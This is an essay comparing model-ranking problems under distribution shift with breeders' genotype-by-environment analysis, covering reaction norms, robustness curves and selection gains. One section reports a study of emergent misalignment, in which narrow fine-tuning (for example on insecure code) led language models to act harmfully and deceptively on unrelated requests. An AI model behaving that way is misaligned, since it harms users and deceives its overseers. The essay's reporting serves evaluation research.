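*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a 2025 paper, argues that the usual test sets are the wrong ones for detecting reliance on misleading features. It derives the conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets it examines still show accuracy on the line. The paper recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break a familiar association.

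This is a good way to build a stress test for misleading features, such as the ink marks beside skin lesions. But a collection of such tests can't show how often better models do worse under the shifts that occur in practice. Similarly, a breeder who kept only the fields where varieties change rank couldn't use them to estimate how common rank reversal is.

### Correlations between shifted tests

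Effective robustness on one shift may not carry over to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025) with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested it on similar examples and on seven other datasets for the same task.

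Two shifted scores can rise together just because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that predicts each shifted score from the in-distribution score, and correlated what was left over. The result is a partial correlation. If the curves are straight lines, it equals

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two shifted tests, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the in-distribution test. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both 0.9. If r₁₂ is 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.21, but if r₁₂ is 0.75, it is −0.32. Two shifted tests can therefore agree quite well overall and still disagree about which models do better than their in-distribution scores predict.

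Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same pair of tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models didn't show stronger correlations. A model that did well on one shifted test could also do badly on another. After training on image captions, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a test drawn from many kinds of text, but 49.7% on one with deliberately scrambled paraphrases, where guessing would give 50%.

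Their units are checkpoints from the same training runs, with three runs per model. These checkpoints aren't independent, because each one develops from the last. If the residual scores of neighbouring checkpoints correlate at 0.9, 100 checkpoints provide about as much information about a correlation as 10 independent models. With 10 models, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so some of the changes of sign could be due to chance.

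On one of the seven tests, every OPT model trained on the more varied text averaged between 49.9% and 50.9%, which is close to guessing, so differences there may be mostly noise. The results are a good reason to use several shifted tests, but they are weak evidence that any particular pair of abilities conflicts.

### Changes of rank in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 compare rankings of recent language models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) ranks ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, first with each benchmark's original evaluation procedure and then with a standardised one. The standardised procedure keeps the questions but changes things like the prompt, the length limit and how software extracts the answer.

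The rank correlation between the two procedures was −0.47 on one benchmark, 0.03 on another and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The evaluation procedure is the environment here, and changing it can reorder models even when the questions stay the same.

Some of the causes were mundane. One benchmark ended each answer at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed only five tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected limits below 16. Raising the limit to 16 increased GPT-5.4's score from 0.3% to 81.4%.

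Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions and found that chance in the selection of questions couldn't explain the changes in ranking among these ten models. But if we treat the ten as a sample of all models, the correlation of −0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.23. The standardised procedure also includes debatable choices, such as using one AI model as the judge, so its ranking may not be the true one.

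In two pairs of closely related tasks with different scoring rules, the models' ranking also changed from one task to the other. Kendall's tau, which compares how often pairs of models keep or change their order, was 0.29 for one pair of tasks and 0.24 for the other. Ignoring ties, this means that about 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Yet a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variance in scores across all 23 tasks. This can happen if most of the variance separates very weak models from the rest, because the order among the rest can then change without affecting the total variance much. A researcher who compares an ordinary and a shifted test should therefore use the same procedure for both, or a change in scoring may look like an effect of the shift.

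In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues compared how easily models develop emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated requests. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour. For each behaviour, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest possible increase. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

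In this study, the original models are the genotypes and the fine-tuning datasets are the environments. The researchers left out test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, so the questions varied between datasets. When they kept only the questions common to all the datasets, which left five of the eight behaviours, the models' rank correlation with their original order was 0.905. When they changed the scoring thresholds, the correlation never fell below 0.976. Both checks use averages over all 13 datasets, so they don't show how often two models swap ranks between datasets. Four of the models had averages between 0.197 and 0.236, close enough that small changes could reorder them.

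The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds. The fine-tuning method may also have affected the ranking. It adjusted attention in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, which may be why that model hardly changed.

Domingues and colleagues also found something like underspecification among these different models. In 68% of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a standard eight-question test for emergent misalignment, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. The largest difference within a pair was typically 0.28, four times the difference found when testing the same model on different samples of questions.

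## Fitting response curves when the shift comes in degrees

Blur comes in degrees, as drought and heat do. An engineer who blurs her photographs at five strengths could treat each strength as a separate environment and estimate the ten correlations between them, but this would ignore that strength 3 lies between 2 and 4. Breeders with this kind of data often fit a line to each genotype instead. They can then describe how the genotypes differ across the whole range with a few numbers, and use those numbers to calculate the correlation between any two points, including untested ones.

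### Regression on the environment's average

Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, studied 277 barley varieties from a world collection, grown for several seasons at three sites in South Australia. They rated each season at each site by the average yield of all the varieties, because rain, soil and disease all affect barley and no single measurement of these conditions shows how good a season was.

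The method has two steps. The breeder first averages the scores of all the genotypes in each environment. She then plots each genotype's scores against those averages and fits a straight line:

score of genotype *i* in environment *j* = *G*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*E*ⱼ + error

Here *E* is the environment's average and *b* is the genotype's slope. *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data* describes each of these lines as a linear reaction norm.

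The invented plants A, B and C averaged 91 cm in moist soil and 81.3 cm in dry soil, a difference of 9.7 cm. A and B each lost 12 cm, so their slope is 1.24. C lost 5 cm, so its slope is 0.52. The three slopes average 1, as they always do when every genotype is measured in every environment. A slope therefore shows only how sensitive a genotype is compared with the others in the trial. If every plant had lost twice as much height in dry soil, the slopes would be the same.

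Lian and de los Campos (2015), in *FW*, criticise the usual procedure because it treats the environments' averages as exact and estimates them without allowing for interaction. The first problem is worst in small trials. With three genotypes, each genotype's own score makes up a third of the average, so an error in that score affects both sides of the regression. With 50 training runs, the effect would be small.

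Estimating the slopes well also requires enough environments. In *Finlay–Wilkinson random regression for yield and yield stability prediction in cereals*, Sandro, Blancon and colleagues (2026) took four oat varieties, each tested in more than 200 combinations of place and year, and fitted the line to random subsets of 2 to 200 of these environments. The estimates changed little once a subset contained about 20 environments. But some subsets of two or five contrasting environments gave slopes within 5% of the slope from the full data and did better than larger subsets of similar environments.

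This follows from the standard error of a slope, which is inversely proportional to √Σ(*x* − *x̄*)², where *x̄* is the average position of the tests. Two tests at *x* = 0 and *x* = 5 give a standard error about 4.5 times smaller than five tests spaced evenly between 2 and 3. But a line always fits two points perfectly, so two tests can't show whether the response is straight. If there are only a few years, an unusual one can also distort the slope badly.

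### An intercept and a slope for every run

Random regression replaces the environment's average with a measured quantity *x*, such as temperature or the strength of a blur. At each *x*, the breeder compares a genotype with the average of all the genotypes there, and models the difference as *a* + *bx*. The intercept *a* and the slope *b* vary from one genotype to the next. The method estimates how much each varies and whether they vary together, so three numbers describe the whole population:

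variance at *x* = var(*a*) + 2*x* cov(*a*, *b*) + *x*² var(*b*)

covariance between *x*₁ and *x*₂ = var(*a*) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂) cov(*a*, *b*) + *x*₁*x*₂ var(*b*)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives r_g between any two points.

The variance is a quadratic in *x*, so it has a single lowest point. Its rate of change is 2 cov(*a*, *b*) + 2*x* var(*b*), which is zero at

*x* = −cov(*a*, *b*)/var(*b*)

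Lines tend to cross near this point of smallest spread. If the intercepts and slopes are normally distributed, half of all pairs cross within *s*/*s*_b of it, where *s* is the standard deviation of the genotypes' values at the point and *s*_b is the standard deviation of their slopes. A genotype's value at this point is also uncorrelated with its slope, so the top-ranked genotype there is as likely as any other to have a steep line.

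For retrainings of one model, training may put the point of smallest spread close to the training distribution. Every run trains until its error on that kind of data is low, and the engineer discards any run that scores badly on it. Nothing similar limits how much the runs differ on blurred photographs. This interpretation could be wrong. If the runs that are best on ordinary photographs also lose the least accuracy under blur, cov(*a*, *b*) is positive, and the smallest spread would be at a negative blur strength, which doesn't exist.

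Suppose the interpretation is right and *x* = 0 stands for ordinary photographs. Suppose also that the intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the slopes have a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is zero. The table shows how well a test at each strength would predict the runs' true accuracy at strength 5.

| Blur strength | Standard deviation | Correlation with strength 5 | Pairs that change order by strength 5 |
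|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 3% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.9999 | 0.4% |

The ordinary test barely predicts the ranking at strength 5, but a test at strength 0.5 predicts it almost perfectly. Once the slopes account for most of the differences between runs, adding blur widens those differences without changing the ranking.

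The mild test still needs enough photographs to limit noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 points with 50,000 photographs, its standard deviation is about 1 point with 500. The reliability at strength 0.5 would then be 0.21, and the observed correlation with a noise-free test at strength 5 would drop from 0.98 to 0.45.

### One gradient or several

The 50 ResNet-50 retrainings in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* show that distribution shifts don't all lie on one gradient, along which a single mild stress test would predict all the severe ones. If they did, severe pixelation, altered contrast and motion blur would all lie far from ordinary photographs, and the runs' scores on them should have correlations close to 1 (or −1, if two of them lay in opposite directions). Instead, the correlations were weak, and every 95% confidence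 interval included zero. With 50 runs, such an interval can't extend above about 0.5.

Noise can't explain such weak correlations either. For motion blur, the random selection of 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.13 points. The observed standard deviation is 0.7 points, so the reliability is above 0.95.

A single gradient still doesn't fit the results when the tests are ordered by the runs' average accuracy, as in Finlay and Wilkinson's index. Average accuracy under pixelation lay between the averages under motion blur and on ObjectNet. If the reaction norms were straight, the variance in accuracy under pixelation couldn't exceed the larger of the variances on the other two tests. But the standard deviation under pixelation was more than three times as large as either of the others. Tests that are about equally hard on average can therefore differ greatly in how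 much the runs' accuracies vary.

A better model would give each run a separate slope for each kind of corruption. A run's performance under mild pixelation might then predict its performance under severe pixelation but not under motion blur. The published ResNet-50 results can't confirm this, because they cover only the highest severity of each corruption.

Breeders can look for several gradients without choosing them in advance. *Genotype × Environment Interaction Analysis in Plant Breeding* (Semahegn, 2026) describes AMMI (additive main effects and multiplicative interaction), which removes the average effects of genotype and environment, then splits the remaining interaction into separate axes. The related GGE biplot method removes only the environments' averages.

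Using the second method on raw accuracies could easily mislead an engineer, because pixelation alone accounts for 82% of the ResNet-50 variance summed over the six tests (counting ordinary photographs as one). The first axis would therefore explain at least 82% of the variance even if the six sets of scores were uncorrelated, which could look like evidence of a single gradient. If she first divides the scores on each test by their standard deviation, the first axis would explain only about a sixth of the variance if the scores were uncorrelated, or somewhat more by chance.

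### Robustness curves that cross

Researchers who study adversarial attacks have measured response curves directly. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, chosen to cause a wrong answer, and the size of that change is a natural gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed describing a model by a curve instead of its score at one size. For each size ε, the curve gives the share of inputs for which some change of size ε or less can cause an error. This share never falls as ε grows, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change.

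Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use two invented classifiers to illustrate the danger of testing at only one perturbation size. At size ε, the first has an error of 50% and the second makes no errors. At 2ε, the first still has an error of 50%, but the second gets everything wrong.

They found real crossings among models trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The entries below are the percentages of images that an attack could make a model misclassify, so lower is better. Attack size is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

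| Training method | Size 1 | Size 4 | Size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 38 | 68 | 92 |
| Robust loss | 43 | 57 | 73 |
| Large margins with adversarial training | 42 | 63 | 84 |
| Large margins for two kinds of distance | 54 | 74 | 91 |

Adversarial training gave the best result at size 1 and the worst of the four defences at size 8. Four of the six pairs of defended models changed order between those sizes, although two of these reversals depend on a gap of only 1 point at one of the sizes. The reversal between adversarial training and robust loss is much clearer, with adversarial training 5 points ahead at size 1 and 19 points behind at size 8.

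These crossings show that results on a mild test can predict results on a severe one poorly, even along a single gradient. But each row is a model trained by a different method, and the methods prepared the models for different kinds or sizes of attack, so there is no reason to expect that training pushed them all to the same score at any one point on the gradient. Models retrained from different seeds might cross much less often once the attack is large enough to separate them.

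Testing at a few more sizes doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate sets of perturbation sizes, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is better at every size in the first set and the other is better at every size in the second. Real models may have more regular curves, but the proof shows that good interpolation depends on some assumption about the shape of the curves.

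Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results for only one perturbation size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) still described a fixed size as the standard evaluation and argued for reporting the whole curve. It recommended minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the model fail on each image. Sorting the images by the size of that change gives the whole curve. A weak attack may miss the smallest change and make the model look more robust than it is.

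### Heifers, pigs and the choice of gradient

Animal breeders also ask how far a ranking holds along an environmental gradient. Mota, Arikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-trait GWAS of reaction norm parameters reveals environment-responsive loci influencing reproductive performance*, fitted random regressions to 200,258 records of whether young Nellore cows in South America had calved by 28 months. They graded the environments by how heavy the heifers in each group were at about 17 months, after allowing for their genes. This resembles Finlay and Wilkinson's index, but it uses a different trait from the one being analysed, so errors in the fertility records can't affect the gradient.

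The genetic correlation was only 0.18 between the poorest and best environments, which lay three standard deviations below and above the average. Correlations between the average environment and the others ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. Mota and colleagues listed the top 90 sires for poor, average and good environments. Only 13 sires appeared on all three lists, but 68 appeared on both the average and the good lists. A breeder who tests sires in average environments would therefore choose reasonably well for good environments and much less well for poor ones.

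Heritability rose from 0.19 in the poorest environments to 0.41 in the best, and the genetic variance roughly tripled. If the reaction norms are straight, this tripling and the correlation of 0.18 imply that the spread is smallest about 1.8 standard deviations below the average environment. The variance would then dip slightly before rising, but Mota and colleagues report a steady increase, so the figures agree only roughly. Either way, the spread is smallest towards the poor end. It may be narrow there because hard conditions hold all the heifers back, which is a different reason from the one suggested for trained models.

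The best gradient can also depend on the trait. Freitas, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Definition of Environmental Variables and Critical Periods to Evaluate Heat Tolerance*, compared seven climate variables for ten traits of Large White pigs. They chose maximum temperature for five traits, including litter size, and relative humidity for the other five, including fat depth. Across the chosen gradients, the genetic correlation averaged 0.99 for fat depth, but for the number of piglets weaned it averaged 0.75 and fell as low as −0.27.

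The low correlations for number of piglets weaned should be interpreted cautiously, partly because that trait had only 6,059 records, the fewest of the ten. The method for choosing a climate variable also gave half the weight to how much the animals' slopes varied along it, which favours variables that show a strong interaction. An engineer would introduce the same bias if she tried seven corruptions and reported only the one that separated her runs most.

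Using all the weather variables together creates a different problem, because the model can need hundreds of coefficients. Bussiman and colleagues had daily records of eight variables for their pig farms. Fitting a separate slope for each variable on each day would require 240 random regression coefficients for 30 days of weather, or 800 for 100 days. They instead calculated how similar the farms' weather had been and assumed that a pig's genetic response would be similar on farms with similar weather. This left only one extra variance to estimate.

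Including outdoor weather made the model fit better but didn't improve its predictions. For growth, the accuracy of the predicted breeding values was about 0.79 or 0.80 with or without weather, and the weather interaction explained only about 1% of the variance. Yet when Bussiman and colleagues treated growth on each farm as a separate trait, the genetic correlations between farms ranged from 0.03 to 1.00. Some of the low values may be noise from farms with few records. The pigs also lived indoors, so outdoor weather may not have reflected the differences between farms that mattered most.

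An engineer could likewise describe each stress test with numbers for blur, contrast, noise and so on, and assume that similar tests rank models similarly. The pig results suggest checking whether those numbers predict rankings on a new test, because a better fit to the old tests doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Curvature, ceilings and extrapolation

A small amount of curvature can make a prediction far from the data much less accurate. Suppose each run in the blur example also has a curvature term, *cx*², and *c* varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. This term contributes only 4% of the variance between runs at strength 1, so the engineer could easily miss it, but it contributes half at strength 5. Adding the term lowers the correlation between strengths 1 and 5 from 0.997 to 0.83 and raises the share of pairs that change order from 3% to 19%.

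One way to find curvature is to measure how far a genotype's scores scatter around its fitted line. Semahegn describes a 1966 method by Eberhart and Russell that reports this scatter alongside the slope. *Genetic basis of phenotypic plasticity and genotype × environment interactions*, a study of tomatoes, uses the variance around the line as a measure of non-linear plasticity. Measurement noise also adds to the scatter, so an engineer would first need to subtract the noise expected for a test of that size.

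The curve may bend sharply. For models of handwritten digits and of clothing, Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the robustness curve change near the perturbation size used in training. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to that size. An engineer who fitted a line to results from smaller perturbations would then overestimate robustness to larger ones.

Accuracy is also bounded. Extreme blur eventually leaves every model guessing, so a spread that widens at first has to narrow again, whereas straight lines would keep moving apart. A small spread at extreme blur would not be useful, since the runs would have similar accuracy only because they had all failed.

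When values are near 0% or 100%, the engineer can fit the lines on the log-odds scale. Mota and colleagues did something similar for a yes-or-no trait, whether a heifer calves early. They assumed each heifer has an unseen tendency to calve early, fitted straight lines to that tendency, and predicted a "yes" when it passed a threshold.

Guessing sets a floor on accuracy with either scale. On questions with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25% right however severe the shift is. The fitted curve has to level off at that floor, or the engineer has to leave out the shift strengths at which most runs are guessing.

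Breeders most want predictions at the ends of a gradient, where data are often scarcest. Freitas and colleagues left out the top and bottom tenth of each climate range when they estimated genetic correlations, because the extremes had few records. The heifer correlation of 0.18 is for the very ends of the scale, where there were probably few groups, so it may depend heavily on the assumption that responses are linear.

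Sandro and colleagues checked their fit directly by predicting yields in environments left out of it and comparing them with the real yields, after subtracting each environment's average. The correlation averaged 0.33 for barley and 0.52 for wheat, but it varied with the environments they used, from 0 to 0.62 for barley and from 0.05 to 0.82 for wheat. An engineer can run the same check by fitting each run's curve to blur strengths 1 to 3 and comparing its predictions with the measured scores at strength 5. She has an advantage over the breeders because she can produce as many severely blurred photographs as she needs.

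## Choosing a model, and the tests to choose it by

An engineer with 50 retrained models usually has to keep one of them. She can test them all today, but she wants the one that will do best on the data it meets later. Breeders who test animals in one environment and farm them in another have a formula for what such a choice is worth. They call the result the correlated response to selection:

gain in the target environment = *i* × r_g × √(R₁R₂) × *s*₂

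The selection intensity, *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen candidate's test score exceeds the average. For the best of 50 candidates, it is about 2.25. R₁ is the reliability of the test used for choosing, R₂ is the reliability of a test in the target environment, and *s*₂ is the observed standard deviation of scores in the target environment.

Part of the chosen run's lead is luck, so its true value in the test environment is only *i* × √R₁ true standard deviations above average. Multiplying by r_g gives its expected lead in the target environment, and multiplying that by √R₂ × *s*₂, the true standard deviation there, converts it to points.

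The product r_g × √(R₁R₂) is the observed correlation, so the engineer can predict her gain without estimating r_g. For the 50 ResNet-50 classifiers in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the observed correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22, and the standard deviation on ObjectNet was 0.2 percentage points. Choosing the run with the best ordinary score should therefore raise ObjectNet accuracy by 2.25 × 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.1 points, which is one more correct answer per 1,000 photographs.

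If she tests in the target environment, the gain is *i* × R₂ × *s*₂. On severely pixelated photographs, where the standard deviation was 2.4 points, the gain is 5.4 points before allowing for noise, and with 50,000 photographs noise reduces it very little. The next table shows how the gain depends on the number of runs.

| Runs to choose from | Selection intensity | Expected gain when pixelated |
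|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.8 points |

Training ten models gives two thirds of the gain from training 50, so an engineer with a limited budget would often do better to train ten and spend the rest on a test that resembles the target.

### When a substitute is the better test

Dividing the gain from one environment by the gain from testing in the target itself gives

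relative gain = r_g × √(R₁/R₂)

This ratio can exceed 1. Suppose a hospital has 300 labelled images from its new scanner, too few for a reliability above 0.3. The engineer could instead imitate the new scanner's look on a large archive of old images and get a reliability of 0.9. If r_g between the imitation and the real scanner is 0.8, the relative gain is 0.8 × √3, or 1.39, so the imitation is the better test by 39%. It stays ahead as long as r_g is above 0.58. The answer to Falconer's question about where to select animals likewise depends on whether a clearer view of the trait makes up for the imperfect correlation. (Using both sets of images would be better still.)

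In *Genetic Correlation as a Concept for Studying Genotype-Environment Interaction*, Burdon pointed out in 1977 that forest sites are largely permanent while breeders keep creating new genotypes. He thought it much easier to grow each genotype on a few sites whose relation to the others is already known, and extrapolate. Some of those sites would also show genetic differences more clearly than others. Stress tests can work the same way. Once somebody has measured how a set of tests correlate across many runs, later runs from a new pipeline need only the most informative few, provided the correlations still hold.

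### The 0.8 threshold

Animal breeders often use a genetic correlation of 0.8 between environments as a threshold, below which they expect changes of rank to matter for a breeding programme. Agha and colleagues credit the figure to Robertson's 1959 paper. Their three correlations for tilapia are all below 0.8, and they warn that selecting fish in one country may bring less gain in another.

Breeders also use low correlations to decide how to analyse their data. Song, Zhang and Ding (2020), in *The superiority of multi-trait models with genotype-by-environment interactions*, found correlations of 0.62 to 0.72 between pigs on two farms, one in Beijing and one in Fujian. Pooling the two herds as if they shared an environment made genetic predictions only 1.1% more accurate on average with one standard method. Treating each trait as a different trait on each farm improved accuracy by 1.0% to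 3.8%.

With equal reliabilities, selecting in the wrong environment brings 80% of the possible gain when r_g is 0.8 and 79% when it is 0.79, so 0.8 is not a special threshold. Whether the remaining 20% is worth recovering depends on the resources needed to recover it.

For dairy cattle, *Genomic selection improves the possibility of applying multiple breeding programs* (2019) describes a break-even genetic correlation (r_g), above which one joint programme for two environments makes more genetic progress than two separate ones. In *Optimization of dairy cattle breeding programs for different environment*, a single programme that tested every bull's offspring in both environments gave the highest average gain when r_g was above 0.61 and both environments were equally important. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge site, gives a similar rule of thumb of 0.6 and explains it by the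 cost of running two programmes.

A simple calculation gives a sense of where a break-even correlation of 0.61 comes from. Suppose candidates vary equally in two environments, their scores are free of noise, and a breeder picks the one with the best average. In each environment, that candidate's expected lead over the average candidate is √((1 + *r*)/2) times that of the best candidate for that environment, where *r* is the correlation between scores in the two environments. When *r* is 0.61, the ratio is 90%, so a joint programme loses about a tenth of the gain. Splitting the programme also loses some gain, because each half has fewer animals to choose from and fewer offspring to judge them by. A break-even at 0.61 would mean that this loss is about a tenth too.

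The break-even value changes with those conditions. *Benefits of cooperation between breeding programs* examined the effects of heritability, selection intensity, the number of offspring per bull and the size of the programmes. Slagboom, Sørensen and colleagues add in *Effects of specific breeding lines for organic dairy production in Denmark* that two breeding goals can also diverge for economic reasons, since organic and conventional farmers may value the same trait differently.

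Hardly any of this accounting applies to trained models. The same 50 runs can all be candidates for both environments, so an engineer can choose a specialist for each without reducing the number of candidates. She does have to store and monitor two models and work out which one should handle each input. Suppose the runs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.4 points under each of two shifts, and a correlation of 0.8 between the shifts. Choosing one model for both gains 5.1 points on each, and choosing two specialists gains 5.4. On 100,000 images a year, the difference is about 280 errors, which might easily justify a second model in a clinic but not in a photo album.

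If the two shifts are instead completely uncorrelated but the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, two specialists gain 0.13 points more than one model, or 130 fewer errors a year. By the breeders' threshold this case is far more serious than the first, yet using one model adds less than half as many errors. An engineer who used 0.8 as a pass mark would be ignoring the spread between her runs, which can matter more than the correlation.

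### Variation that stays hidden until conditions change

The formula assumes that the engineer already has a test on which her runs differ, but she may not have one. Geneticists have the same problem with cryptic genetic variation, which stays hidden under ordinary conditions.

The best-known experiments concern Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins keep their working shape. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist described fruit flies that had too little working Hsp90, because of either a defective copy of its gene or a drug that blocks the protein. A small percentage of the flies developed deformed eyes, wings, legs or other parts. The kind of deformity depended on the flies' stock, which suggested that the stocks already carried different gene variants whose effects Hsp90 had been masking. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred from the affected flies, the deformities became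 more common, and after several generations they appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90.

In 2010, however, Valeria Specchia and colleagues reported that a shortage of Hsp90 also lets transposons, pieces of DNA that can move around the genome, cause new mutations. Some of the deformities may therefore have come from new mutations rather than hidden genetic differences. A test that involves further training of a model raises the same problem, because the training could create differences as well as reveal them, whereas testing the model on blurred photographs leaves its weights fixed.

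A threshold can hide variation. Reid and Acker, in *Properties of phenotypic plasticity in discrete threshold traits*, describe traits that take one of two forms, depending on whether an underlying quantity, the liability, exceeds a certain value. Genotypes can differ greatly in liability and still look identical if they are all on the same side of the threshold. An environment can also change the liability without any visible effect.

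Classification works like this too. A model's answer is right as long as the right category has the highest score, however narrow the margin. Suppose margins vary from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 1, and average 4 for one model and 3 for another. On a test of 500 photographs, both would probably score 100%, though their expected error rates are 0.003% and 0.13%. If a shift lowers every margin by 3, the error rates become 16% and 50%.

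In this example, the engineer could have found the difference without any shifted data by measuring margins instead of accuracy. That works only if the shift lowers both models' margins by similar amounts. The classifier that relies on ink marks could have wide margins at the first clinic and still fail at the second.

### Fine-tuning with a constraint

Yang and Park found a way to expose hidden differences between models with ordinary data. Their 278 models had learned city maps of varying quality. After fine-tuning on the angle task, most still did well on questions like those in the fine-tuning data, with a median accuracy of 0.89. Models that could not generalise to the shifted questions often scored as well on these familiar ones as models that could.

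Yang and Park suspected that fine-tuning let a model with a poor map compensate by reshaping the map to fit the examples. The models whose weights changed most during fine-tuning did tend to generalise worst (r = −0.40). Yang and Park then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on how far the model's internal activity moved from that of a saved copy, which they updated at intervals. A model could still learn the task, but mostly by using the map it already had.

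Accuracy on the ordinary questions now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Its correlation with accuracy on the shifted questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67, with a bootstrap interval of 0.08 to 0.24 for the increase. By the breeder's formula, choosing the model with the best ordinary score would produce about a 30% larger gain in accuracy on the shifted questions with the constraint than without it, if the spread on those questions stayed the same. Like a shortage of Hsp90, the constraint removes something that had been hiding differences.

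However, both scores behind the 0.67 figure come from constrained models, so it doesn't measure how well the constrained test would pick a model for ordinary fine-tuning.

Other results suggest that the constrained test does measure something lasting. When Yang and Park transferred the internal activity of 29 models to three weak ones, the improvement depended on how well the donor generalised under the constraint, but not on how well it generalised after ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21). They also used the constraint to pick two donors from the ten Pythia-410M runs. One had scored only 0.30 on the shifted test after ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the ten. Yet with transfer from a deep layer, both donors raised a weak model from 0.28 to around 0.5.

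A test that constrains models too strongly can make good ones look bad. Two models that normally generalised well did noticeably worse when the penalty was strong and the saved copy never changed. An engineer would therefore have to tune the penalty on models whose performance under shift she already knows.

A test that takes less compute checks, before any fine-tuning, whether a simple linear formula can recover the correct angle from the pretrained model's internal activity. Of the 27 models that did best on this test, 7 were among the 15 that generalised best, compared with 2 of the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. The sample is too small to be sure that the linear test is better.

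### When nobody knows the target

The breeder's formula requires a target environment, but an engineer often has only a list of things that might go wrong. The next table shows the expected gain, in percentage points, from choosing the best of 50 runs. It uses the ResNet-50 spreads for four corruptions and treats the runs' scores on them as uncorrelated and free of noise, which is roughly what the data suggest.

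| Choose by | Pixelated | Contrast | Motion blur | Brightness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelated photographs only | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Average accuracy on all four | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.49 |
| Average after scaling to equal spread | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.18 |

If the four corruptions are equally likely and all errors are equally bad, average accuracy is the best measure to choose by. Using it is nearly the same as choosing by accuracy on pixelated photographs alone, because the runs differ much more on those than on the other corruptions. Scaling the scores spreads the gain more evenly across the corruptions but loses much of it. On a fifth corruption uncorrelated with all four, every row would have an expected gain of zero. Adding tests helps only if they cover, or correlate with, the conditions in which the model will be used.

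A stress test also loses value as people use it. The simplest reason is that the best score is partly luck. The best of the 50 runs on ObjectNet should score about 0.45 points above average, but with a reliability of roughly 0.4, only about 0.18 points of that lead reflect a real difference between runs. Retesting that run on new photographs from the same source would correct the estimate.

A more serious problem begins when the engineer changes the pipeline to improve the score. If she adds pixelated photographs to the training data, the new runs may all do well on the pixelated test because they were trained for it, and the correlations she measured over the old runs no longer apply to them. Breeders' correlations can change too. Agha and colleagues found that the genetic correlation between tilapia in Malaysia and India was below 0.2 for the first few generations after the move and then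 rose, while the one between Malaysia and China stayed near 0.7. They could not determine why. An engineer can protect herself by keeping at least one shifted test that she never uses to train or choose models.

### Predicting performance without target data

Several recent methods try to rank models for a new environment without labels from it. Some use unlabelled examples, for instance by checking how confident a model is on the new photographs or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the method's rank correlation with true performance exceeded 0.7.

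Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions, the kind of data that earlier studies had mostly used. None was effective on photographs from new wildlife cameras. On groups of people or birds that don't fit a common association, such as blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women, some methods ranked the models in almost reverse order, with correlations as low as −0.96. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models make wrong predictions with high confidence on these groups, so choosing by confidence favors the wrong model. The failures disappeared when they divided another dataset by category, without such an association.

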